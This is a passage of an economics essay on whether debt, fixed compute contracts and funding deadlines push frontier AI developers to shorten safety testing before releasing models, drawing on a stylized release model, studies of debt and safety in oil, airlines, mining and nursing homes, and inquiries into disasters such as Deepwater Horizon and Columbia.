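| Cash runs out on day 10 | 10 days | 7.2% |
| A valuable funding offer expires on day 20 | 20 days | 5.1% |

### Chips that are already paid for

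The $20 million a day is what the developer earns after paying for compute. Say the new model would bring in $40 million a day and use $20 million of compute. For each day of delay, a developer that buys compute by the hour loses the $40 million but saves the $20 million. Under a take-or-pay contract it saves nothing, so a day's delay costs the full $40 million and the best testing period drops from 36 days to about 15.

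The size of the bill still doesn't matter. If the supplier had charged twice as much for the same chips, the answer would still be 15 days. The developer launches earlier because it can no longer avoid the cost by waiting.

But fixed payments bring the release forward only if the chips would otherwise sit idle. If researchers can do work worth $10 million a day on them, the delay costs $30 million a day and the developer tests for 24 days. If the research is worth $20 million a day, it tests for 36 days, as before. In the paper on allocating compute, Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, customers and internal use. As long as compute stays scarce, Anthropic can use a delayed model's chips for other work, so take-or-pay terms give it little extra reason to hurry.

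The effect would be stronger in a slump, or if the spare chips were poorly suited to other work, a risk that Anthropic mentions in the same filing. Even then, a large research program could probably use some of those chips. Gan calculates from one developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

Spare chips could also speed up the tests. If spare chips made the chance of an incident halve every 10 days of testing instead of every 21, a developer losing $40 million a day would test for 18 days, half as long as in the original case, and end up with the same 3% risk. I wouldn't count on this for every kind of test, since outside experts and laboratory work don't get faster when a developer has more chips.

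### When someone else bears part of the loss

A company can't pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as costing $30,000, so they take too little care. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, because a court can't collect the rest.

In the release model, owners who can lose at most $10 billion treat a $20 billion incident as a $10 billion one and test for about 15 days. They test for 27 days if they have $15 billion to lose, and not at all if they have $6 billion or less, because even the first day of testing would cost them more than it saves. This matches Shavell's result that care starts at zero for the poorest parties and rises with their assets. A developer with both only $10 billion to lose and idle take-or-pay chips would also launch on day 0.

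The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, which can change the release date it chooses. If courts treated 36 days of testing as careful enough, and the whole $20 billion consisted of legal claims, the developer with $10 billion to lose would test for the full 36 days. That would cost it $722 million in lost profit, compared with about $906 million for launching on day 15, counting the risk of a payout. Shavell found that negligence gives a stronger incentive for care in general, but this depends on courts knowing how much testing was enough, which would be hard with a new kind of model.

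Insurance is a less reliable remedy. If the person with $30,000 bought full coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else, so many people in that position won't buy it. Governments can require them to, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make customers more careful when insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful when they can't.

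Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, used the same figure of $20 billion to assess whether frontier developers could pay, because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, that several startups probably couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise new money. OpenAI and Anthropic could now pay it from cash, and their shareholders have far more than $20 billion to lose. The limit on shareholders' losses therefore matters mainly for a much larger catastrophe, or for a developer whose value has already collapsed.

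Lenders can bear the loss too. Jensen and Meckling compared a heavily indebted owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money, who keeps most of the winnings and loses only a small stake. Economists call the result risk-shifting. Here is an example with a company that owes lenders $10 billion:

| $ billion | Test first | Rush and succeed (50%) | Rush and fail (50%) | Average if it rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
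| Value of the company | 12 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Lenders receive | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Owners keep | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Rushing lowers the company's average value by $2 billion but makes the owners $2 billion better off. Without the debt, they would own the whole company, so they would test first.

Lenders can anticipate this. If they expect the company to rush, they will lend only $6 billion against its promise to repay $10 billion (leaving interest aside), so the owners pay in advance for the risk of a rushed release. That gives the owners a reason to accept limits on how they use the money. Accident victims can't protect themselves this way, because they never negotiated with the company. Suppliers with long leases, and guarantors such as Broadcom, are in roughly the same position as the lenders.

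### Safety spending that benefits creditors

Debt can also discourage a company from making a worthwhile investment, a problem known as debt overhang. *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) explains why. Suppose a developer could raise the company's value by $300 million by spending $200 million on more testers and compute. If default is a real possibility, part of that gain goes to creditors, because they become more likely to be repaid. If creditors get $150 million of it, the owners gain only $150 million from spending $200 million, so they refuse.

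Myers was writing about investment in general and counted maintenance, research and staff training as investments of this kind. Safety testing fits the description well. The problem is hard to solve by contract. A lender could demand every worthwhile test, but the managers estimate what a test is worth, and they can always estimate low.

Debt overhang may make a launch riskier without changing its date. If underfunded tests took 31 days instead of 21 to halve the chance of an incident, the best length of testing would still be about 36 days. The developer would then launch with a 4.5% chance of an incident instead of 3%, which would not show up in a comparison of launch dates.

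Myers found that this distortion arises only when the debt is still outstanding after the company makes its investment decision, as most of Anthropic's leases will be when it tests its next few models. The distortion also requires creditors to doubt that they will be paid, so a developer with plenty of cash keeps nearly all the benefit of its own safety work.

### Running out of cash or missing an offer

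A bill that comes due too early can also force a developer to release before the best date. A developer that would prefer to launch on day 36 has to launch on day 10 if its cash runs out then and only a launch will bring in more. This case supports the critics most clearly, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to that position today.

Launching early raises the developer's expected cost by about $311 million, so it would still benefit from waiting. If it needed to borrow $1.3 billion to last the extra 26 days, it could pay $300 million for the loan, or 23% for less than a month, and still come out ahead. Lenders might still refuse. One reason is debt overhang, since part of the new loan's benefit would go to existing creditors. Myers also showed that offering a higher interest rate can reduce the amount a company is able to borrow, because the larger repayment makes the company less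 likely to invest and repay. A new lender may also be unable to tell a developer with a good model and a temporary shortage of cash from one with a poor model.

An early launch helps only if it brings in money before the company runs out of cash. A company with 10 days of cash wouldn't be saved by business customers who pay 30 days after they receive a bill. It might be saved if the launch persuades investors to put in money, which makes this case similar to a funding deadline.

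Suppose an investor will pay only if the model is out by day 20. Launching then instead of on day 36 has an expected cost of about $104 million, so the developer should meet the deadline only if the offer is worth over $104 million more than its next-best source of money. That difference may be far smaller than the amount invested. If missing the deadline only delayed $5 billion by three months, the delay would cost about $100 million at 8% interest, and waiting until day 36 would be slightly better. If the developer had to raise the $5 billion elsewhere on terms that were 3% worse, it would lose $150 million and should launch on day 20.

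Fixed bills make such an offer more valuable, because a company that must pay suppliers next month has more to lose by turning it down. Deadlines should make launches cluster just before them, whereas idle chips or a limit on the owners' losses would shorten testing throughout the year.

### Pressure to test for longer

An unsafe model can drive customers away. If an incident would cost the developer $10 billion in lost business on top of the $20 billion, the best length of testing rises from 36 days to 48. Trout finds that the risk of losing customers does more to prevent harm to customers than harm to outsiders, and is less effective when buyers can't see how safe a product is. Business customers that switch easily between developers should give them a fairly strong incentive to make models safe, but these customers also punish a late launch.

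Debt can weaken this discipline. A company that cuts quality saves money now and loses sales later, and its owners care less about those sales if creditors might have taken over by then. Suppose skipping some tests saves $500 million today and costs $1 billion of future profit. Owners who see a 60% chance of losing the company before then expect to lose only $400 million of that profit, so they skip the tests. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make a company's promise of high quality less credible for similar reasons.

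They also found an exception for companies whose assets would sell for a lot in a liquidation. Without debt, the owners could ruin the company's reputation and still keep the money from selling its buildings and machines. Debt gives lenders first claim on that money, so the owners have more reason to protect the reputation. The exception probably applies less to Anthropic, because other companies own most of the chips and buildings it uses.

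Customers may also avoid a developer because its finances look weak. Jensen and Meckling gave the example of people who bought large computers in the 1970s and depended on the maker for repairs and new software. Much like lenders, these buyers had a stake in the maker's survival. A bank that has built its systems around one developer's models is in a similar position. To reassure the bank, the developer may be more careful about incidents, but it may also want to show fast growth, which a new model helps it do.

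Lenders, who gain nothing extra from a hit model, can restrict new borrowing or demand audited accounts. Jensen and Meckling argued, however, that lenders would have to more or less run the company themselves to completely remove its incentive to gamble. Broadcom's guarantee protects the senior lenders, so Broadcom has more reason than they do to care how Anthropic tests its models.

Fixed payments can make a developer more careful. If a $20 billion incident would leave it unable to pay its suppliers, and its owners would then lose a company worth $40 billion to them, they should test for 57 days, longer than if they had no bills. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company's level of care depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. If the main threat is a huge legal claim, the company may take more care than one with no money worries. If the main threat is weak profits,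 it takes even less care than the limit on its losses alone would predict. A valuable developer with enough cash and large future bills looks more like the first company, and one about to run out of money looks more like the second.

### Harm to people outside the company

The figures so far include only the developer's own costs. If the incident also did $80 billion of harm to people who could never recover their losses from the developer, the best length of testing for society would be 84 days. If users also lost $20 million in benefits for each day without the model, the best length would fall to 64 days. A developer with no debt or fixed bills would still launch on day 36, because its calculation leaves out the harm to outsiders.

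Competition can widen this gap even without debt. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that owe nothing to lenders or suppliers. They race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, but it would take 69 under a common speed limit chosen to maximize the companies' joint payoff. Each company wants to arrive first and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

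In Gan's model, companies can rush to release even without debt. The model can't be used to measure how much of the real rush comes from competition, because Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose a speed assumed at the start. Even the 69-month limit leaves out losses to everyone outside the three companies.

Liability law can make a developer pay for some of those losses, but only up to what the developer can afford. Large debts reduce that amount, since victims may have to share the developer's remaining assets with lenders and suppliers.

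## What studies of other industries find about debt and product safety

Theory alone can't settle whether fixed payments shorten testing, and there are too few frontier developers for a statistical test. But economists have studied how debt and financial pressure affect thousands of oil wells, factories, flights and nursing homes. The closest match to releasing a model early is completing an oil well too soon.

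### Oil wells completed early

After drilling a shale oil well, a company chooses when to complete it and start producing. The well produces most in its first month, so the oil price at that time matters a lot. In early 2015, companies had a clear reason to wait, because oil for delivery in six months cost about 11% more than oil for immediate delivery. A company could lock in the higher price and leave its oil in the ground at almost no cost.

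*Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) studied 69 oil and gas companies. The 2017 version covers 3,557 wells. The most indebted fifth of companies started production about a month earlier than the others, which cost them $124,000 per well, or 5% of its value.

Oil companies renegotiate their credit on a schedule set in advance. Highly indebted companies completed 145% more wells in the month before a renegotiation than in the month after, compared with 63% more at companies with little debt. The schedule was already in place when oil prices fell, so the rush can't be explained by lenders choosing to renegotiate with companies that looked weak.

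Gilje and colleagues found that the indebted companies were completing wells early to improve their collateral. The companies weren't short of cash, and completing a well cost about $3.5 million and brought in at most $350,000 a month, so an extra well made a company's cash position worse for at least 20 months. But banks put a higher value on a well that is already producing, and they can also use a new well to estimate how much oil is likely to lie nearby. Early completion raised the value of the collateral by an estimated 6.9% to 13.8%. The owners may even have gained overall, if better loan terms were worth more to them than the lost profit.

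This result makes the large cash balances at Anthropic and OpenAI less reassuring. Lenders can't use an AI model as collateral the way they use a well, but investors can learn something about a developer's later models from a successful launch. A developer with two years of cash could therefore still have a reason to hurry before a funding round. A month is also longer than the 22 days between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release.

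But the oil study measures lost profit, not safety, and the companies weren't assigned debt at random. Managers who borrow heavily may also be impatient. Gilje and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing wells within the same six-mile square and by comparing the same companies before and after a renegotiation, but they can't remove it entirely.

A shortage of cash can also slow a project down. Other research on oil producers found that financially constrained companies were less likely to complete wells, plausibly because each one costs millions of dollars to finish. A developer that is still paying to train a model is in a similar position. Once training is over, launching is relatively cheap, so the developer is more likely to act on the incentive to finish early.

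### Injuries and recalls when money is tight

Spending on safety is easy to cut because the benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tested whether companies cut this spending when they have less money. They matched US government injury records for 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of 2,251 parent companies from 2002 to 2009.

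When a parent company's debt as a share of its assets rose by 22 percentage points, a typical amount of variation in the sample, injuries rose by 5.6% the next year. At an average workplace, that would raise injuries from about 41 per 1,000 workers to 44. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day rose by 6.5%. These estimates compare each workplace with itself over time, so they rely on the 7,918 workplaces that appear in the records more than once.

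Higher debt came before more injuries, but injuries didn't predict higher debt later, so accident costs probably didn't push companies into borrowing. Something else could still have caused both. A company might borrow to expand, then have more accidents because its new workers are inexperienced. Cohn and Wardlaw warned against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

They therefore looked at three events that, for reasons unrelated to safety, changed how much cash companies had. The table shows how much injuries changed when a company's yearly cash flow changed by a typical amount (one standard deviation).

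| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad | Those whose parent had foreign profits | 8.7% fewer when cash rose | Companies with foreign profits may differ in ways the data don't show |
| Credit crisis of 2007–2008 | Those whose parent had a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more when cash fell | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
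| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies | 8.4% fewer when cash rose | Only 19 parent companies |

The percentages are rough, because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each event brought in or took away. But the three events affected largely unrelated sets of companies, so hidden differences are unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time. In the tax-break and oil-price tests, cash also made more difference at companies with more debt. I find this fairly convincing evidence that a lack of money makes workplaces less safe.

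The effects are modest, though. In the release model from the previous section, idle chips doubled the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 6%. An 11.9% increase would raise it from 3% to less than 3.4%. We can't simply apply a factory injury rate to a rare AI disaster, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about theories in which debt has large effects.

The study's measure of debt also fits AI developers poorly because it counts only what a company has borrowed. It would leave out Anthropic's $276.2 billion of minimum cloud payments. The results on cash are probably a better guide, since a compute bill uses cash just as interest does.

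Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. Two of the tests used events that reduced cash flow across a whole industry, which makes it less likely that the companies' own mistakes explain the results.

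Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they happen only after somebody finds a defect and the company acts on it. A company short of money may put off an expensive recall, in which case recall counts understate the difference in safety between companies with more debt and those with less. But a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

Lenders can also make a company less safe once they gain control. When a company breaks a loan covenant, its creditors can intervene in how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety declined after such breaches because of pressure to cut costs. Broken covenants usually follow bad news, which might harm safety even if the lenders did nothing. Still, the finding qualifies the argument that lenders have little to gain from a rushed launch, because a lender may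 dislike gambling on an unsafe product and also want to cut the staff who make it safe. AI XPV's lenders lack this kind of control over Anthropic because it isn't their borrower.

### Airlines with low profits

Accidents are rare, so it takes many years of data to find out what affects them. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) covers 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was about 7.4% lower. At early-1980s accident rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

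The relation between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. So the main reason for it can't be that some airlines have managers who are consistently better at both making money and running a safe airline.

The smaller airlines in the sample showed the strongest effect, and the largest showed no clear effect. There were too few accidents to prove that size made a difference, so Rose also used reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, which may be partly because struggling airlines have some reason to report less.

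Critics of AI companies can't use Rose's main result as evidence about debt, because operating margin leaves out interest. Two airlines with the same flights and operating costs have the same margin even if one is deep in debt. Rose also tested interest coverage, which compares earnings with the interest an airline owes. The results were mixed, and among small airlines, those that could cover their interest more easily reported more incidents.

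Cohn and Wardlaw summarize another airline study, by Dionne and colleagues (1997), which found some effect of debt on accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. The two studies suggest that low profits and near-insolvency are more dangerous than debt on its own. OpenAI's loss in the third quarter of 2026 was bigger than its revenue, which is so far outside the normal range for an airline that we can't use Rose's estimate to work out how much riskier OpenAI should be.

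Airlines in financial distress also provide worse service. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), also cited by Cohn and Wardlaw, found that these airlines mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. Bankruptcy protection seems to have the opposite effect. Research on insolvent airlines found that under protection, the share of flights canceled fell by 8% and the share arriving at least 15 minutes late fell by 9%. After the airlines left bankruptcy, cancellations rose to 3% above their original level.

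A bankrupt airline can reject leases and renegotiate labor contracts, so it has less to pay even though its finances look poor. That fits the idea that pressure to make payments causes the harm, but doesn't prove it. A bankrupt airline may also drop its most troublesome routes, and a late flight is very different from an unsafe one.

### Booms and profit targets

A company can cut corners on safety without any debt if each day of delay costs it enough. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates this effect from a lack of money by studying metal mines in the United States. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash to spend on safety, but stopping work for safety also costs more because the lost output is worth more.

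In the mines studied, injuries and safety violations rose substantially when prices went up. Injuries fell when a mine had more cash but its lost production was no more expensive than before. Both a shortage of cash and the cost of lost production therefore affect safety, but the cost of lost production had the stronger effect in a boom.

I think this is the most relevant result for Anthropic. Like a mine in a boom, it has plenty of cash and more demand than it can serve. Paying off all its suppliers would barely change how much it loses by releasing a model late. OpenAI faces similar losses from delay and has less money, so it is under pressure from both. The comparison is limited because rushed work injures miners, while a developer can withhold a model from customers until testing is finished.

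Profit targets create another kind of pressure. Caskey and Ozel found that companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher rates of injury and illness than those that beat them comfortably or missed them completely, according to The Pump Handle. A company that needs one more cent of profit per share can get it by putting off training or maintenance, while a company far below the forecast gains little from doing so.

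Madsen found the same pattern in the accident records of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. For every 10% that an airline's profits were above or below its goal, the chance of an accident was 7% lower, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. This is evidence against the view that the weakest companies are always the most dangerous. It doesn't directly contradict Rose, who studied mostly earlier years and used a model in which accidents could only rise or fall steadily with profit.

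Neither study proves that managers traded safety for profit, because companies that land close to a target may differ from the rest in other ways. But now that Anthropic is a listed company, the pattern suggests that a quarter in which one launch would decide whether it meets forecasts deserves more scrutiny than one in which it is far ahead or far behind, regardless of its debt.

### Buyouts that add debt and change the owner

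When a private-equity firm buys a company, it usually borrows much of the money, and the company then has to repay the loan. A buyout therefore raises the company's debt, but it also brings in new owners with their own plans, which makes it hard to tell what caused any change in safety.

The most worrying evidence comes from nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that going to a home owned by a private-equity firm raised patients' risk of dying during their stay or in the next 90 days by 11%. The study used US government records from 2000 to 2017, which include 4.2 million short-stay patients and 1,674 homes that were sold in 128 deals.

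A simpler comparison shows an increase of only about 2%, because the homes took in healthier patients after a buyout. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using patients' distance from nursing homes. Most people choose a nursing home close to where they live, so someone whose nearest home belongs to a private-equity firm is more likely to end up there, and the distance has nothing to do with how ill they are.

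After buyouts, nursing homes' interest payments more than tripled, and nursing assistants spent 3% fewer hours per patient. Quality fell mainly at homes with larger debts and other liabilities, as we would expect if debt were part of the cause. But it also fell mainly at homes bought by funds that specialize in healthcare, so the owners' methods probably mattered too. The funds chose which homes to buy, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly corrected for this.

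Other buyouts have made companies safer. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates improved significantly after private-equity firms bought companies. They suggested that a company with no outside shareholders to impress can focus on running its operations well instead of on short-term results. Gupta and colleagues also cite Bernstein and Sheen's (2016) study of restaurants among those that found benefits from private equity.

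Since buyouts normally add debt, these results show that better management or relief from the stock market can outweigh the harm debt does. Anthropic has just done the opposite of a buyout, moving from private ownership to the stock market. If Cohn and his coauthors are right about why safety improved, listing could put more pressure on Anthropic's safety work than its suppliers' debts do.

### What protects safety, and whether AI developers have it

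Customers can punish a company for poor quality only if they notice it. Supermarkets are a good test because anybody can see an empty shelf. Matsa (*Running on Empty*, 2011) used records that government staff collect for the US consumer price index to measure how often stores ran out of goods. Chains with heavy debts ran out 8% to 9% more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* (2011). Safeway, for instance, took out several loans in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. This saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimated that it reduced long-run profits by about $68 million as customers went elsewhere.

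Debt also harms the quality that customers can see, but competition can do a lot to restore it. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, found that competition from Walmart reduced empty shelves by about a third, roughly four times the size of the effect of heavy debt. AI customers can quickly tell whether a model writes good code or keeps crashing, but not whether it would help someone order dangerous DNA if the filters failed. Competition should therefore make developers work hard on code quality and reliability, but it may lead them to neglect hidden risks like this one.

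Publishing test results helps only if buyers act on them. The US government gives nursing homes star ratings for quality, but earlier research cited by Gupta and colleagues found that patients responded to the ratings weakly or not at all. Businesses that buy AI can compare products and switch much more easily than frail patients can. But a company choosing a model for customer service has little reason to care about the model's biological risks, because they would mostly fall on other people.

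Inspectors can catch safety problems that customers don't see. Rose suggested that US aviation regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, which would explain why those airlines' safety didn't depend on their profits. Restaurants also face hygiene inspections. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio do some of this checking for AI, but they depend on the developer for access and can't stop a launch the way an aviation regulator can ground an airplane.

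Inspections also check only what the rules cover. Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules, which seems to contradict the finding that they have more injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the earlier study was small and didn't follow the same workplaces over time. They also suggest that a company short of money may cut safety spending that inspectors don't check. An AI developer could similarly run every test listed in its safety policy but drop the open-ended search for unanticipated problems.

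None of these studies isolated the effect of legal liability, so their evidence on it is indirect. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each additional workplace injury lowers a company's value by about $99,000, through higher wages, lost work and other costs, yet companies with more debt still had more injuries. Having to pay for harm evidently doesn't prevent all of the damage from financial pressure. AI developers might pay for a smaller share of the harm they cause, because the victims of an AI disaster can't demand higher pay in advance as workers can.

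The clearest harm from debt at airlines was among those that owed more than they owned, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to that point. However, the oil companies that rushed their wells had no immediate cash problem either, and Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries even at ordinary listed companies. Being far from default seems to protect a company from the worst effects of debt, but not from the pressure to look good before it asks for more money. Because OpenAI needs to keep raising money, it is more like the oil companies than Anthropic is, at least until Anthropic has spent what it raised in its share sale.

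## Accidents that followed financial pressure

Statistical studies can find that accidents become more common when money is tight, but they rarely reveal who skipped a check or why. Official inquiries sometimes can, because investigators read internal emails and question the people who wrote them. These five accidents all followed pressure over money or time:

| Accident | Main pressure | Safety decision it affected |
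|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | The daily cost of a rented rig, on a well that was late and over budget | Skipping checks and changing the last steps of the job |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | A rival's aircraft | Letting one sensor trigger software that pushed the nose down |
| Texas City refinery, 2005 | Budget cuts | Keeping outdated equipment and cutting training |
| Space shuttle Columbia, 2003 | A launch date meant to keep political support | Flying before engineers had explained a known fault |
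| Space shuttle Challenger, 1986 | A crowded launch schedule | Flying with seals that had eroded on earlier flights |

BP and Boeing had debts, as most large companies do, but the official findings concern budgets, schedules and competition from a rival's product, not interest payments. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how deadlines and costs affect safety work than of how debt does.

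### A rig that cost $400,000 a day

In April 2010 BP was finishing an oil well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico, using the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean supplied and crewed. On April 20 oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 workers. The well was $58.34 million over budget by then, according to the federal investigation published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator. BP had planned to have the rig at its next well by March 8, six weeks before the explosion.

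BP decided to have the Deepwater Horizon install the well's lock-down sleeve, which holds the inner pipe in place during production. A cheaper rig often does this later, but BP expected its choice to save 5.5 days of rig time and about $2.2 million, or $400,000 a day.

That choice affected the last steps of the job. To protect the sleeve, BP got permission to set a cement plug 3,300 feet below the seafloor, although the rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling explains in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* that BP's final plan had the crew replace heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater before setting the plug. The weight of the mud had been holding back the oil and gas. BSEE's investigators concluded only that the cost-saving choice may have led to further complications.

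BP also made a smaller saving by not installing extra centralizers, the fittings that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. A contractor's computer model suggested that BP needed more than the six it had, and BP flew 15 more to the rig. John Guide, who led the wells team, objected that they would take 10 hours to install. At $400,000 a day, that time would have cost about $170,000, while the blowout cost BP tens of billions of dollars. Even at a low figure of $20 billion, the extra centralizers would have been worth the time if they cut the chance of a blowout by 1 in 120,000.

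But Guide also had a safety argument, since the new centralizers had the wrong design and parts of them might come off inside the well. BSEE's investigators also concluded that the oil and gas came up through the bottom of the pipe rather than through the cement around it, so the missing centralizers, the most famous shortcut at Macondo, may not have caused the blowout.

The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill listed nine decisions that increased the risk and found that seven of them saved time. It reviewed thousands of pages of documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses, but couldn't say whether anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. BSEE's investigators also found no explicit trade-off, but named cost- and time-saving decisions as a contributing cause. Since even a search that thorough didn't catch anyone choosing money over safety, the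 lack of an incriminating email at an AI developer is weak evidence that financial pressure had no effect.

BP stood to lose far more from a blowout than it could save by hurrying, so the company as a whole had reason to be careful. But it had delegated the decisions to people it judged partly on cost. BSEE's investigators examined 13 performance reviews, and 12 included cost savings as a measure. While planning the well, the Macondo team listed 23 risks and filed all of them under cost, production or schedule, and none under health and safety. An AI developer with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could make the same mistake if it rewards managers mainly for shipping on time.

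Reserved compute can also make delay costly, but a developer can give its researchers the chips meant for a delayed model. BP couldn't use the rig elsewhere until it had finished at Macondo, so the daily cost probably put more pressure on BP than it would on a developer that is short of compute.

### A rival's aircraft and a budget cut

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) put production pressures first among its five themes and described "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete. That pressure led the company to cut costs, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

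The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from just one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. In both crashes that reading was wrong, and the pilots couldn't regain control. Boeing had designed the MAX so that pilots of older 737s would need little extra training, and many of them didn't know MCAS existed.

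In the committee's full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). So competition was one cause among several. The case still counts against the view that debt is the main danger, because Boeing was spending billions of dollars a year on share buybacks at the time, which a company desperate to pay its lenders would struggle to do.

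In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. After BP merged with Amoco in the late 1990s, its chief executive had ordered refineries to cut fixed spending by 25%. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that the cuts reduced the number of operators and the training budget, even though much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. Attempts to replace a 1950s drum that vented flammable material straight into the air also failed because of the cost. Executives asked for another 25% cut in late 2004, but this was too close to the explosion to explain years of neglect.

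The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that cost-cutting had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe." BP disagreed; its own investigation hadn't named budget decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's article *CSB*. The two accounts differ partly over whether to count indirect causes, such as a budget cut that can leave a dangerous drum in service for years. BP also had an interest in a narrower explanation.

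Safety staff, training and maintenance are fixed costs too, and a company can cut them more easily than it can break a contract. An AI developer that had to save money quickly would have to look for savings outside its minimum payments, in costs it still controls, including the salaries of the people who test its models.

### A deadline without creditors

NASA has no shareholders or lenders, but schedule pressure preceded both accidents that destroyed a space shuttle. In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA wanted to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. NASA's plan depended on launching a section of the station called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. If the agency missed that date, it risked losing support for expanding the station. OpenAI is in a somewhat similar position with the investors it needs to fund its later growth.

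The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the February 19 launch date for Node 2 was realistic when NASA first approved it. Other flights then slipped while that date did not change, which left NASA with 10 flights to launch in less than 16 months. Managers planned extra shifts, had staff work through the holidays and did more tasks in parallel. These measures don't necessarily make a flight less safe, but managers also reduced some of the testing. In December 2002 they estimated that Node 2 would probably launch one to two months late, but kept February 19 as the target.

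A month later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The board thought the Node 2 date may well have subtly influenced how managers handled the foam problem. Its formal statement of the accident's organizational causes is firmer and includes schedule pressures and years of limited resources.

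The board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, said that every manager had denied any schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board decided that the evidence supported the workers. We should therefore give little weight to an AI executive's assurance that nobody feels rushed, and it would be better to ask the people who run the tests.

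The same problem had appeared with Challenger 17 years earlier. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on previous flights, which the design didn't allow for, but each safe landing made the erosion seem more acceptable. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, a pace that the official inquiry criticized. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, wrote that engineers couldn't work fast enough to satisfy strict safety criteria and still keep to the schedule, so the criteria gradually changed to let flights go ahead. In findings quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, the board concluded that schedule pressure and other failings from the Challenger period had returned before Columbia's last flight.

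NASA could have moved the Node 2 date without breaching a contract, and its managers originally assumed they could move it if they had good reason. But the date became nearly impossible to move once they promised it to the people who controlled their budget. A developer can put itself in the same position by telling investors when to expect a new model, whatever its compute contracts require.

### Postponed checks and unheeded warnings

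In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, a large piece of foam came off another shuttle's tank. NASA normally had to fix such a problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. This time managers only asked for an analysis by December 5, after the next launch was due. They later postponed the deadline, so Columbia also flew before the analysis was finished. At Macondo, the contractor Halliburton apparently didn't have test results showing that its cement mix was stable until after workers had pumped it into the well.

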